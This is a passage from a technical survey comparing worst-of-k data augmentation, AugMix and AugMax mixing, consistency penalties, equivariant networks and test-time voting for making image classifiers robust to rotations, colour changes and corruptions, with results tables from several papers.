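| 1 | 81.2% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 81.1% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 82.5% | 79.7% | 76.3% |

MRT gained 1.4 points from one draw to ten and 0.6 from ten to twenty, then lost 0.7 at fifty. There are no error estimates, but the results at k = 1 give a rough idea of the noise. MRT and MDA are the same algorithm when there is only one draw, yet their results differ by 0.5 points. The 2.0-point gain from one draw to twenty may well be real, but the differences between ten, twenty and fifty draws are too small to interpret.

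The gains are much smaller than for rotations and shifts, where ten draws instead of one raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 10 to 13 points. Selecting by batch could explain the difference, and so could the choice of test. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy on bright photographs, each with its own fixed lighting, rather than under the worst brightness for each image. Their measure is closer to accuracy under random transformations, which hardly changes when training removes rare failures.

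Other details evidently matter more than k. In a separate experiment on the same SVHN change, MRT reached 70.9% and MDA 69.5%, which is 8 to 14 points below their results in the table above. Robey and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

A full comparison with grid search would be practical for hue alone. Training with a grid of 36 hues, 10 degrees apart, would take about 13 times as long as normal training, compared with 4.3 times as long for ten random draws. None of the colour studies discussed here reports such a comparison.

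### Sampling or gradients

Robey and colleagues compared the three algorithms on SVHN and two traffic-sign datasets, GTSRB and CURE-TSR. They trained each classifier on labelled images without the change and tested it on images with it.

| Dataset and change | Ordinary training | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brighter | 30.5% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, higher contrast | 55.9% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 55.2% |
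| GTSRB, brighter | 40.3% | 50.4% | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, higher contrast | 44.5% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 75.3% |

They conclude that sampling generally makes classifiers more robust than using gradients does. They recommend MRT or MDA when the data contain many different levels of a change, because random draws expose the classifier to more variety. They recommend MAT when there is a single difficult change. Sampling is also the only option when G has no usable gradient.

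The table supports this advice only in part. Every row covers a single kind of change, yet MAT trails MRT by 19 points on both SVHN rows and leads it by 14 on the brighter GTSRB signs. MAT's starting point may be part of the reason for these uneven results. According to the pseudocode, MAT always starts from a code of zeros, so it may try only a few of the possible settings. The more successful gradient search of Yang and colleagues started from random settings.

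Selecting the worst draws made little difference compared with training on all of them. Robey and colleagues also ran nine tests that applied learned or known changes to new datasets. In one, they applied a model of snow learned from ImageNet photographs to images of traffic signs. Across these nine tests and the seven above, MRT was ahead of MDA in eight, behind in seven and level in one, with an average lead of 0.2 points. On the evidence so far, most of the benefit comes from a realistic G. For example, accuracy on a set of Japanese characters with new background colours rose from 47.9% to about 89% with either algorithm.

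Two other experiments used a single value of k. With MRT-10, Robey and colleagues learned G from mild weather and tested the classifiers on severe weather. In the heaviest snow, accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training with labelled images of mild snow added. With MDA-3, they combined two learned changes, and accuracy on images that were both brighter and lower in contrast rose from 13.6% to 49.9%. Neither experiment compares MRT with MDA, so they do not show how much selecting the worst draws contributed.

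### One transformation for the whole dataset

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched for a sequence of changes that lowers a model's accuracy across images, rather than the worst change for each image. Each sequence contains three or five operations, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness or extra red, each at one of 20 or 30 strengths. Operations can repeat, and their order matters. With five operations, their CIFAR-10 set contains about 250 billion sequences.

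The order in which changes are applied to an image can have a large effect. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 44.2% when Hsiung and colleagues searched for the most harmful order of five changes, compared with 59.7% for a random order.

Volpi and Murino's random search draws K tuples, applies each to the same sample of images, and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy. Their training method starts with a list that contains only the unchanged image. It then repeats the following steps:

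1. Train for a while, giving each image a random tuple from the list.
2. Run the search on a sample of training images, with K = 100.
3. Add the tuple it finds to the list.

Transformations found in earlier searches stay on the list, so the model continues to train on them. Because the search runs only occasionally, this method takes much less computation than worst-of-k training. On CIFAR-10, 100 searches over 2,000 images take 20 million forward passes, while the 500 epochs of training between them cover 25 million image visits. With r = 2, the searches add about 27% to the computation.

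The table compares this method with random augmentation, which draws a new tuple from the full set for every image. CamVid contains street scenes, and the model labels every pixel. Each cell gives accuracy under the worst tuple found by a random search, then accuracy under the worst found by an evolution-based search.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Random search in training | Evolution search in training |
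|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.0% / 12.2% | 94.1% / 92.7% | 97.7% / 97.9% | 97.9% / 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.4% / 56.5% | 89.9% / 86.2% | 90.4% / 86.7% | 91.5% / 91.3% |
| CamVid | 45.8% / 31.1% | 81.2% / 81.1% | 82.5% / 82.4% | 82.0% / 82.2% |

Random augmentation again accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the random search gave a clear gain on MNIST, where both methods used a million weight updates. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs. This was despite longer training, with at least 500 epochs for the models that used the search and 200 for those that used only random augmentation. The search also helped MNIST models on digits from other sources, raising accuracy on SVHN from 39.5% to 47.4%.

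The evolution-based search keeps a population of ten tuples, recombines the most harmful ones and randomly changes some of their operations. On MNIST, after about 310 evaluations, it typically found a tuple more harmful than 99.9% of random ones. The same number of random draws would do so only 27% of the time. In Barbany Mayor's spatial experiments, by contrast, an evolution strategy did no better than random draws with the same amount of computation. A likely reason for the difference is that a tuple has separate parts, so an operation that is harmful in one tuple often remains harmful in another.

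In training, Volpi and Murino used only K = 100 for the random search and a similar budget of 110 evaluations for the evolution-based one. Their K has a different effect from the k in worst-of-k training. With a larger K, the search finds a tuple that fools the model on more images at once, but it can still miss a colour change that fools the model on only a few.

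## Corruptions and mixed augmentations

In most of the experiments on rotations and colours, the training and test images contained the same kinds of change. In practice, photographs also suffer from sensor noise, blur, fog and compression, and nobody can list every such fault in advance. A designer may want a classifier to withstand corruptions that can be simulated during training, or corruptions that never appear in training. Researchers usually use "corruption robustness" to mean the latter.

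### Known corruptions

For a known corruption such as fog, the perturbation set is a range of severities, and worst-of-k training works as before. If the loss rises steadily with severity, though, the heaviest fog is always the worst, and the program can train on it without a selection pass. The worst of ten uniform draws would average only 91% of the maximum severity. Searching makes more sense when the corruption has other settings, such as the direction of a motion blur, or when the set contains several types. With 15 equally likely types, ten draws include any particular one only half the time.

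Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that a network adapts easily to a corruption that its training images contain. In a small experiment, they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, to some training images and motion blur to the others. Test error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it. A single random draw per image therefore seems to give a network enough exposure to each corruption, at least for average accuracy.

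Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* that training on a specific corruption may lower accuracy on clean images and under other corruptions.

### Benchmarks for unseen corruptions

The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. Each applies 15 corruptions to the ordinary test images at five severities, which gives CIFAR-10-C 750,000 images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, simulated weather, and digital effects such as compression. By convention, researchers leave these corruptions out of the training augmentations.

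The simplest score is the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities. For ImageNet-C, most papers report the mean corruption error, or mCE, which compares a network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E is the network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, then

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

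Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. A lower mCE is better, and 100 means as many errors as AlexNet. Because mCE is relative to AlexNet, it can differ from the percentage of images a network gets wrong. In Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), *AugMax*, for example, an ordinary ResNet-18 has an mCE of 87.5 and an error rate of 69%.

Both scores average over severities instead of taking the worst one, so training with even a perfect search optimizes a different quantity from the one these benchmarks measure.

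### MaxUp and the number of copies

Gong and colleagues ran the largest experiments on training with the worst of several augmented copies, but they measured natural accuracy, not robustness to corruptions. Their theorem linking the worst copy to a penalty on steep losses doesn't cover fog or blur either.

The ImageNet experiments used CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Each network trained on the worst of four CutMix copies of each image. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, this raised natural accuracy from 78.6% with ordinary CutMix to 78.9%. The table mislabels these accuracies as errors. Six other networks gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

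These gains are small, and the search may not account for all of them. Gong and colleagues do not say whether the network trained with ordinary CutMix had the same 20 epochs of fine-tuning as the one trained on the worst copies. Mixed labels also complicate the selection. If a copy is half dog and half truck, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a copy that is nine-tenths dog. When patch sizes differ, the copy with the highest loss may simply be the one with the most evenly mixed label.

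Gong and colleagues also varied the number of copies on CIFAR-100, using Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (Ni, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar method to few-shot classification, where a network has to learn each new class from one or a few labelled images. Each training task contains a few images to learn from and others to test the result. The method draws k augmentations from a pool, adapts the network to each augmented version of the task, and updates the weights on the version with the highest test loss. This takes more computation than ordinary worst-of-k training because every candidate needs its own adaptation.

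The table shows natural accuracy in per cent. The few-shot results are for one labelled image per class.

| Experiment | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 73.64 | not given | 75.26 | 75.19 | 74.37 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.59 | not given | 81.82 | 82.48 | 82.43 |
| Few-shot, CutMix only | 75.97 | 74.93 | 75.08 | not given | not given |
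| Few-shot, large pool | 75.44 | 76.59 | 76.99 | not given | not given |

More copies did not always help. ResNet-110 lost 0.8 points when the number of copies rose from ten to twenty, while the larger WideResNet stayed level. Gong and colleagues recommend more copies for larger networks, which is reasonable given these figures, although the figures cover only two networks.

The variety of the pool also seems to matter in the few-shot results. Choosing the worst of four gained 1.6 points when the pool combined many types of augmentation, but lost 0.9 when it contained only CutMix. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points, so the gain is clear but the loss is less certain.

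Ni and colleagues also tested networks on types of image absent from training, such as aircraft, fungi and sketches. With one of their learning methods, worst-of-k training beat a fixed combination of CutMix and rotation on eight of nine such datasets, by 1.3 points on average. The two augmentation strategies used different pools of augmentations, so selecting the worst sample may not have caused the improvement. The test images were also unfamiliar in subject or style rather than corrupted.

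### Random mixtures and harder mixtures

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a common training method for unseen corruptions. It mixes several altered versions of an image:

1. Make three copies of the image and apply one to three random operations to each, such as a rotation, a shift or a colour change. The strength of each operation is also random.
2. Average the three copies with random weights.
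3. Blend the result with the original image in a random proportion.

If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the altered copies of image x, the mixture is

$$x'=(1-a)\,x+a\,(w_1c_1+w_2c_2+w_3c_3),$$

where a lies between 0 and 1 and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. AugMix also uses a consistency penalty.

AugMax, the method of Wang and colleagues, chooses the operations and their strengths at random in the same way but searches for values of a and w that increase the loss. It starts from random values and takes up to five gradient steps on ImageNet, or ten on smaller datasets, stopping as soon as the network misclassifies the mixture. The network then trains on both the original image and the mixture. The operations need no usable gradient, because the search changes only the proportions in which the transformed copies are mixed.

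The table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Benchmark and network | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 74.75% | 89.49% | 90.36% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNeXt-29 | 71.70% | 89.08% | 92.11% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | 48.46% | 62.67% | 65.75% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | 47.76% | 65.37% | 68.86% |
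| Tiny ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | 23.91% | 36.85% | 38.67% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | 30.91% | 34.58% | 35.01% |

Random mixing accounts for most of the improvement in every row. On ImageNet, AugMax lowered mCE from 83.08 to 82.56, but natural accuracy fell by 0.4 points. An AugMax epoch took 1.5 times as long as with AugMix and twice as long as with ordinary training.

Part of AugMax's lead comes from the new normalization layers Wang and colleagues gave the network. These layers keep separate statistics for original and mixed images and normalize some channels within each image. On another network, WideResNet-40-2, AugMax with these layers beat standard AugMix by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.8 on CIFAR-100-C. When AugMix used the same layers, the leads fell to 0.9 and 1.3 points, which are better estimates of what the search adds.

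### Taking the worst of five strengths

Wang and colleagues also tested a worst-of-k version of AugMix, which they call AdvMix. It draws the operations and mixing weights once, at random. It then draws five sets of strengths, such as rotation angles and shift distances, and trains on the set that gives the highest loss. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C |
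|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| AugMix | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| AdvMix, worst of 5 strengths | 72.36% | 56.89% |
| AugMax | 78.52% | 64.02% |

AdvMix was 5.8 points worse than plain random mixing (AugMix) on corrupted images and 5.9 points worse on clean ones. AdvMix with one draw would be AugMix if the rest of the training was the same, in which case choosing the worst of five draws made the results worse.

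This loss of natural accuracy is surprisingly large, because Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml found that with rotations and shifts alone, the worst of ten draws gave higher natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 than a single draw. One possible explanation is that some AugMix operations destroy detail at high strengths, so the copy with the highest loss often no longer shows the object clearly. Differences in the training set-up could also contribute. Wang and colleagues do not say which normalization layers AdvMix used, and they give no error estimates for this comparison. The AugMax figure in this table is 1.7 points below their main result for the same network.

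The natural way to apply worst-of-k training to AugMix would be to draw k complete mixtures, each with its own operations, strengths and weights, and keep the worst. AdvMix differs slightly from this method, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The few-shot results give some reason to expect the untested method to do better than AdvMix, because its candidates would differ in more ways.

No study discussed in this section both varies k and reports accuracy on unseen corruptions. Gong and Ni and their colleagues varied k but tested on uncorrupted images, while Wang and colleagues measured corruption accuracy only for k = 5. The gains from larger k on rotations may therefore not carry over to unseen corruptions, and a single poor result at k = 5 is not enough to conclude that every larger k does harm.

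A mild search was enough for AugMax when Wang and colleagues varied the search's strength. Raising the maximum number of gradient steps from five to ten changed accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 90.49% to 90.67%. Continuing the search until it found two or three misclassified mixtures, instead of stopping at the first, lowered accuracy to 90.38% and 90.21%, respectively.

### Why similarity matters more than difficulty

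Mintun and colleagues tested whether an augmentation protects against a corruption because the two look alike. To compare them, they used a network with ordinary training and recorded its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes the class scores. Let f(t) be the average change in these numbers when transformation t alters an image. The distance between a set A of sampled augmentations and a corruption is then

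$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where the average runs over random instances of the corruption. Only the closest augmentation counts, because the impulse-noise experiment had shown that a few similar training images are enough.

They took nine common image operations and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between test error and the distance from augmentations to corruption was above 0.6, so networks trained on augmentations more similar to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, and training with shifts helped with that corruption. Solarizing, which inverts the bright parts of an image, can create bright pixels and helped with impulse noise. The measure worked poorly for changes in brightness.

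If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like the original 15, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary network about the same. The table shows error rates for a few training methods. AutoAugment uses a learned list of operations, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

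| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix's fell from 8.9 to 5.3. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broad sets of augmentations generalize better because they are more likely to contain something similar to a new corruption.

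These findings may explain why a larger k need not help. Selecting the worst draw changes only how often the network trains on each type of operation and adds no new types. Random augmentation already supplies many examples of the rare ones. An operation that appears in 1% of draws produces 100,000 training images over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

Selection can even remove useful examples. With k = 5, only 3% of the training images come from the lower-loss half of the draws. Overlaying copies of an image with small shifts produces something like blur, while large shifts produce separate ghost images. If large shifts have higher losses, AdvMix would train mostly on ghost images. AugMax avoids this problem because it leaves the operations and their strengths random. Neither Mintun and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this explanation.

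The difficulty of the training augmentations matters as well as their similarity to the test transformations. AugMax's search improved on AugMix even when both used the same normalization layers. With the ResNeXt-29 network, AugMax made 28% fewer errors than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and 19% fewer under the worst of ten random rotations and shifts. Its advantage therefore extended beyond transformations that resemble its training operations.

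### More recent results

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports newer ImageNet results, including a test on the dissimilar corruptions. Early in training, its method compares how the filters in a network's first layers respond to clean and corrupted images. It keeps the half whose responses change least and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the filters it kept. The table shows natural accuracy and mCE. The AugMix row is probably also for a ResNet-50, though the network is not named there.

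| Training | Natural accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| With filter selection | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix with filter selection | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Modern training with filter selection | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 |

Modern training, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimization, lowered the ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C by 10.2 points. AugMix's mCE was 3.9 points lower than that of ordinary training, and AugMax improved on AugMix by only 0.5 points in the earlier ResNet-18 experiments. The networks differ, but the quality of training evidently matters far more than the search for a harder mixture. Yang, Shi and colleagues did not test AugMax or worst-of-k selection, so their results do not show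 whether either would improve modern training further.

The results on dissimilar corruptions support Mintun and colleagues only in part. AugMix's advantage was 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on the dissimilar set, so it did not shrink. Filter selection fits their claim better. Adding it to AugMix lowered mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised mCE by 0.6 points on the dissimilar corruptions.

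## Adding a consistency penalty or test-time voting

Worst-of-k training uses the original image only to make transformed copies of it. The consistency penalties mentioned earlier also run the original through the classifier, to compare the predictions for the original and the copy. Test-time voting leaves training unchanged, but the trained classifier labels several random transformations of each image and returns the most common label. Both methods can be used with any k.

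### What the penalty compares

Let s(x) be the list of raw class scores for image x, also called logits, and let p_c(x) be the probability of class c that the classifier computes from them. The k transformed copies are x₁ to x_k. Training minimizes the usual loss plus λR, where R is the penalty and λ is its weight. Yang and colleagues compare several penalties, including these:

$$R_{\text{KL}}=\max_{i\le k}\ \sum_c p_c(x_i)\,\ln\frac{p_c(x_i)}{p_c(x)}$$

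$$R_{\ell_2}=\max_{i\le k}\ \|s(x_i)-s(x)\|_2^2$$

$$R_{\text{ALP}}=\|s(x_{i^*})-s(x)\|_2^2,\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{i\le k}\ \mathcal{L}(W,x_i,y)$$

With the KL and squared-distance penalties, training selects the one of the k randomly transformed copies whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the original image, without using the label. With adversarial logit pairing (ALP), it selects the copy with the highest loss, as in ordinary worst-of-k training.

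The searches used with ALP and the KL penalty can select different transformed copies of an image. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a probability of 0.6 on the original image, 0.3 on one copy and 0.95 on another. ALP selects the copy at 0.3 because it has the higher loss, 1.20. The KL penalty selects the copy at 0.95 because its divergence from the original is 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the other copy.

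Yang and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty on the highest-loss copy, which isolates the effect of how the copy is chosen. With ten draws and the usual loss on the original image, choosing the copy by loss gave 76.15% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, and choosing it by KL divergence gave 77.34%. On SVHN, the figures were 91.99% and 92.27%. The CIFAR-10 difference is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the effect of adding the penalty.

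### A penalty or a larger k?

The table shows the main comparison. The cost column gives the computation per training step relative to random augmentation, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. A penalty adds one unit because the original image also needs a forward and a backward pass.

| Training | Cost | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN natural | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
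| One random draw | 1.0 | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Worst of 10 | 4.3 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| One random draw, KL penalty | 2.0 | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| Worst of 10, KL penalty | 5.3 | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

On CIFAR-10, one random draw with a penalty beat ten draws without one by 2.3 points, at less than half the cost. On SVHN the two were about level. Compared with random augmentation, the gain in grid accuracy per added unit of computation was:

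- 15.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on SVHN for the penalty alone;
- 3.9 and 2.3 points for ten draws alone;
- 4.4 and 2.3 points for both together.

With the penalty, raising k from 1 to 10 gains 1.2 points per unit of computation on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on SVHN. Raising k from 10 to 20 requires about as much extra computation as the first increase but gained less than a point. These rates may make training without a penalty look more efficient than it is, because its results may come from the larger of two batch sizes, which would double the computation per update.

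The last two rows of the table differ in more than k. The single-draw model was trained with the usual loss on the original image, while the other was trained with that loss on the transformed copy. This difference hardly matters, since a single-draw model trained with the loss on the copy reached 73.22%.

Mixed batches already run both images through the network, so training with and without the ALP penalty can be compared with equal compute. With ten draws, adding the penalty raised grid accuracy by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on SVHN and 13.4 on CIFAR-100. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 4.5 points.

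The penalized CIFAR-10 model also lost less accuracy on the 7,500-point grid, scoring 1.3 points lower than on the usual grid, compared with 2.5 points lower for the model without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty leaves fewer narrow failures between grid points.

### Which penalty, and how strong?

KL was usually the best of the penalties in these experiments. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the KL divergence is an upper bound on the squared distance between probabilities, and is therefore stricter. But the bound does not apply to their squared-distance penalty, which compares raw scores. Adding 5 to every class score for one image leaves the probabilities and the KL divergence unchanged but can increase the squared distance between scores.

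Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, reached a different ranking and recommend the squared distance. They trained without a search, pairing each image with one fixed transformation, such as a 60-degree rotation. They then tested the models on the worst of five angles between 0 and 60 degrees. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the worst angle was 49.0% without a penalty, 51.1% with the squared distance and 46.6% with KL. For contrast changes, the corresponding figures were 77.7%, 83.4% and 79.5%.

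However, the KL results varied widely over the three training runs, and Wang and colleagues did not try a weight above 1. The KL divergence is often much smaller than the squared distance between scores, so it may need a larger weight. It is therefore still unclear which penalty is better.

The penalty has no effect when its weight λ is zero, and a very large λ pushes the classifier towards giving every image the same output. Yang and colleagues found that grid accuracy stayed fairly level over a large range of weights, and that penalized models beat unpenalized ones across much of that range. Natural accuracy fell as the weight rose.

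They chose the penalty weight by test grid accuracy, which inflates the results for penalized models. At an accuracy of 77% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.42 points, so by a rough calculation the best of ten equally good models with independent errors would look about 0.65 points better than it is. The real inflation is probably smaller, because models trained with similar penalty weights tend to fail on the same images. It cannot explain gains of 6 to 15 points, but it could affect the ranking of penalties that differ by a point or less. Choosing the weight on separate validation images would avoid the problem.

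### Two theorems about invariance

Yang and colleagues support the penalty with two theorems. They divide all images into groups, each containing the versions of one scene that differ only by allowed rotations and shifts. A classifier is invariant if it gives the same output for all images in the same group.

By Theorem 1, if the network can represent every invariant classifier, then any classifier that minimizes the average worst-case loss is invariant. The proof replaces outputs that vary within a group with a single output. For example, if a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.5 on another, the worst-case loss is 0.69. Giving both versions 0.9 lowers it to 0.11. When the label is uncertain, the best single output is the one with the lowest average loss over the group, and varying the output around it can only raise the worst-case loss.

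For an invariant classifier, the worst-case loss equals the natural loss because all transformed versions of an image produce the same output. The theorem therefore also implies that training on the original images, with the penalty constrained to exactly zero, would give a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss. In practice, the penalty has a finite weight and covers only k sampled transformations, so the classifier is only approximately invariant.

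Theorem 2, the result on natural accuracy from the section on rotations, adds the assumption that the label probabilities are the same throughout a group. The classifier with the lowest worst-case loss then also has the lowest natural loss. If every version also occurs in the data and different outputs always have different losses, the reverse holds too, so the best classifier for natural images must be invariant. The assumption about labels would fail for handwritten digits under half turns, because a 6 can become a 9.

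The results on SVHN, whose naturally tilted digits keep their labels when rotated by 30 degrees, agree with the theorems. Adding the squared-distance penalty to worst-of-10 training raised natural accuracy by another half point, to 96.53%. Random augmentation alone lowered natural accuracy by 1.5 points compared with ordinary training, but adding the KL penalty turned this into a gain of 0.7 points.

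On CIFAR-10, adding the KL penalty to worst-of-10 training lowered natural accuracy by 1.4 points, to 90.41%, which is 1.7 points below ordinary training. Tilting a picture of a frog by 30 degrees doesn't change its label, so Theorem 2's assumption about labels seems to hold here. But the theorem also assumes unlimited data, and these networks learned from only 50,000 images, which may have contributed to the drop. The choice of penalty weight may also have contributed, because it favoured grid accuracy.

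Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how correctly labelled extra examples can increase natural error when data are limited. They use a linear model with three weights and a training method that selects the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true values of the first two weights are 1 and 0. The only training example determines the third weight but gives no information about the first two, so the method sets both to 0. An extra example then shows that these two weights add up to 1, and the method sets both to 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second. If the inputs vary much more along the second direction than the first, the overall error rises.

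More data should then reduce the problem, and it did help with rotations and shifts. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, which reached a natural accuracy of 94.6% with ordinary training and 95.0% with worst-of-10 training without a penalty. They then added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which they labelled with an ordinary classifier. This raised natural accuracy to 95.8% and grid accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. A loss of natural accuracy is therefore avoidable on CIFAR-10, although they did not repeat the experiment with the penalties above.

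### Networks with built-in rotations

Another approach is to build invariance into the network instead of training for it. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the input changes the internal outputs in a predictable way. Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-32 with three specialized networks: G-ResNet44 (described earlier), a spatial transformer network, and an equivariant transformer network. The spatial transformer network estimates how an image is positioned and straightens it before classification, and the equivariant transformer network extends this idea. The table gives grid accuracy on SVHN.

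| Network | Without random rotations | With random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 18.85% | 82.60% |
| G-ResNet44 | 25.12% | 84.90% |
| Equivariant transformer | 13.15% | 84.21% |
| Spatial transformer | 36.68% | 79.28% |
| ResNet-32, KL penalty, one draw | not applicable | 90.69% |

None of the specialized networks was robust without rotated training images, and all three performed worse than the ordinary network trained with a penalty. For G-ResNet44, a likely reason is that its built-in symmetry covers quarter turns, while the test uses rotations of up to 30 degrees.

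The comparison on CIFAR-10 is closer. ResNet-32 with a KL penalty and one draw scored 1.9 points higher on the grid than G-ResNet44 trained on random rotations, but its natural accuracy was 3.8 points lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that penalties match or outperform the specialized networks. That is true of grid accuracy, but it leaves out the lower natural accuracy.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, one network predicts the rotation and shift of an image, and a second classifies the image after the program has corrected them. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 84.31%, higher than with any penalty, when the program subtracted the predicted transformation from the true one and applied only the remainder to the original image. A deployed classifier has neither the original image nor the true transformation. When the program corrected the transformed image itself, accuracy was at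 most 44.88%, partly because the second transformation adds more black borders.

Combining a specialized network with a penalty may work better than either alone. Wang and colleagues trained on the worst of five angles with a squared-distance penalty, then measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction. An ordinary ResNet-34 reached 71.1%, and one with built-in rotations reached 73.8%. But an equivariant transformer reached 65.1% when always trained on the 60-degree rotation and only 57.7% when trained on the worst angle.

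### Voting at test time

Engstrom and colleagues observed that classifiers do much better on random transformations than on the worst one, and used this to make predictions more robust. They apply a few random transformations to the input image, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the image's width. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. This requires no extra training computation, but each prediction takes one forward pass per vote.

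A failing region near the image matters only if it is large enough to change the vote. If the classifier fails on 20% of the transformations around an image, wrong labels win a majority of 11 votes 1.2% of the time. This rises to 25% when the classifier fails on 40% of the transformations, and to 75% when it fails on 60%. Voting therefore prevents most errors from small failing regions, which training with ten draws per visit often misses, but makes errors from large ones more frequent.

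The table shows results with and without voting. The angle is the largest rotation used in training.

| Dataset and training | Natural | Natural, voting | Grid | Grid, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 98.71% | 26.02% | 18.80% |
| MNIST, worst of 10, 30° | 99.48% | 99.40% | 97.32% | 96.95% |
| MNIST, worst of 10, 40° | 99.42% | 99.41% | 97.88% | 98.47% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 80.37% | 2.82% | 7.85% |
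| CIFAR-10, random, 40° | 88.83% | 92.50% | 61.69% | 76.54% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10, 30° | 91.34% | 93.38% | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10, 40° | 91.00% | 93.40% | 71.15% | 81.52% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 73.19% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10, 30° | 76.14% | 74.92% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10, 40° | 74.64% | 73.38% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

Voting raised grid accuracy by 10.4 points for the best CIFAR-10 model and by 3.7 points for the best ImageNet model. It also raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 for models trained on rotations, but lowered it on ImageNet after worst-of-10 training. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier lost 12 points of natural accuracy because it often mislabels the rotated copies used in the vote.

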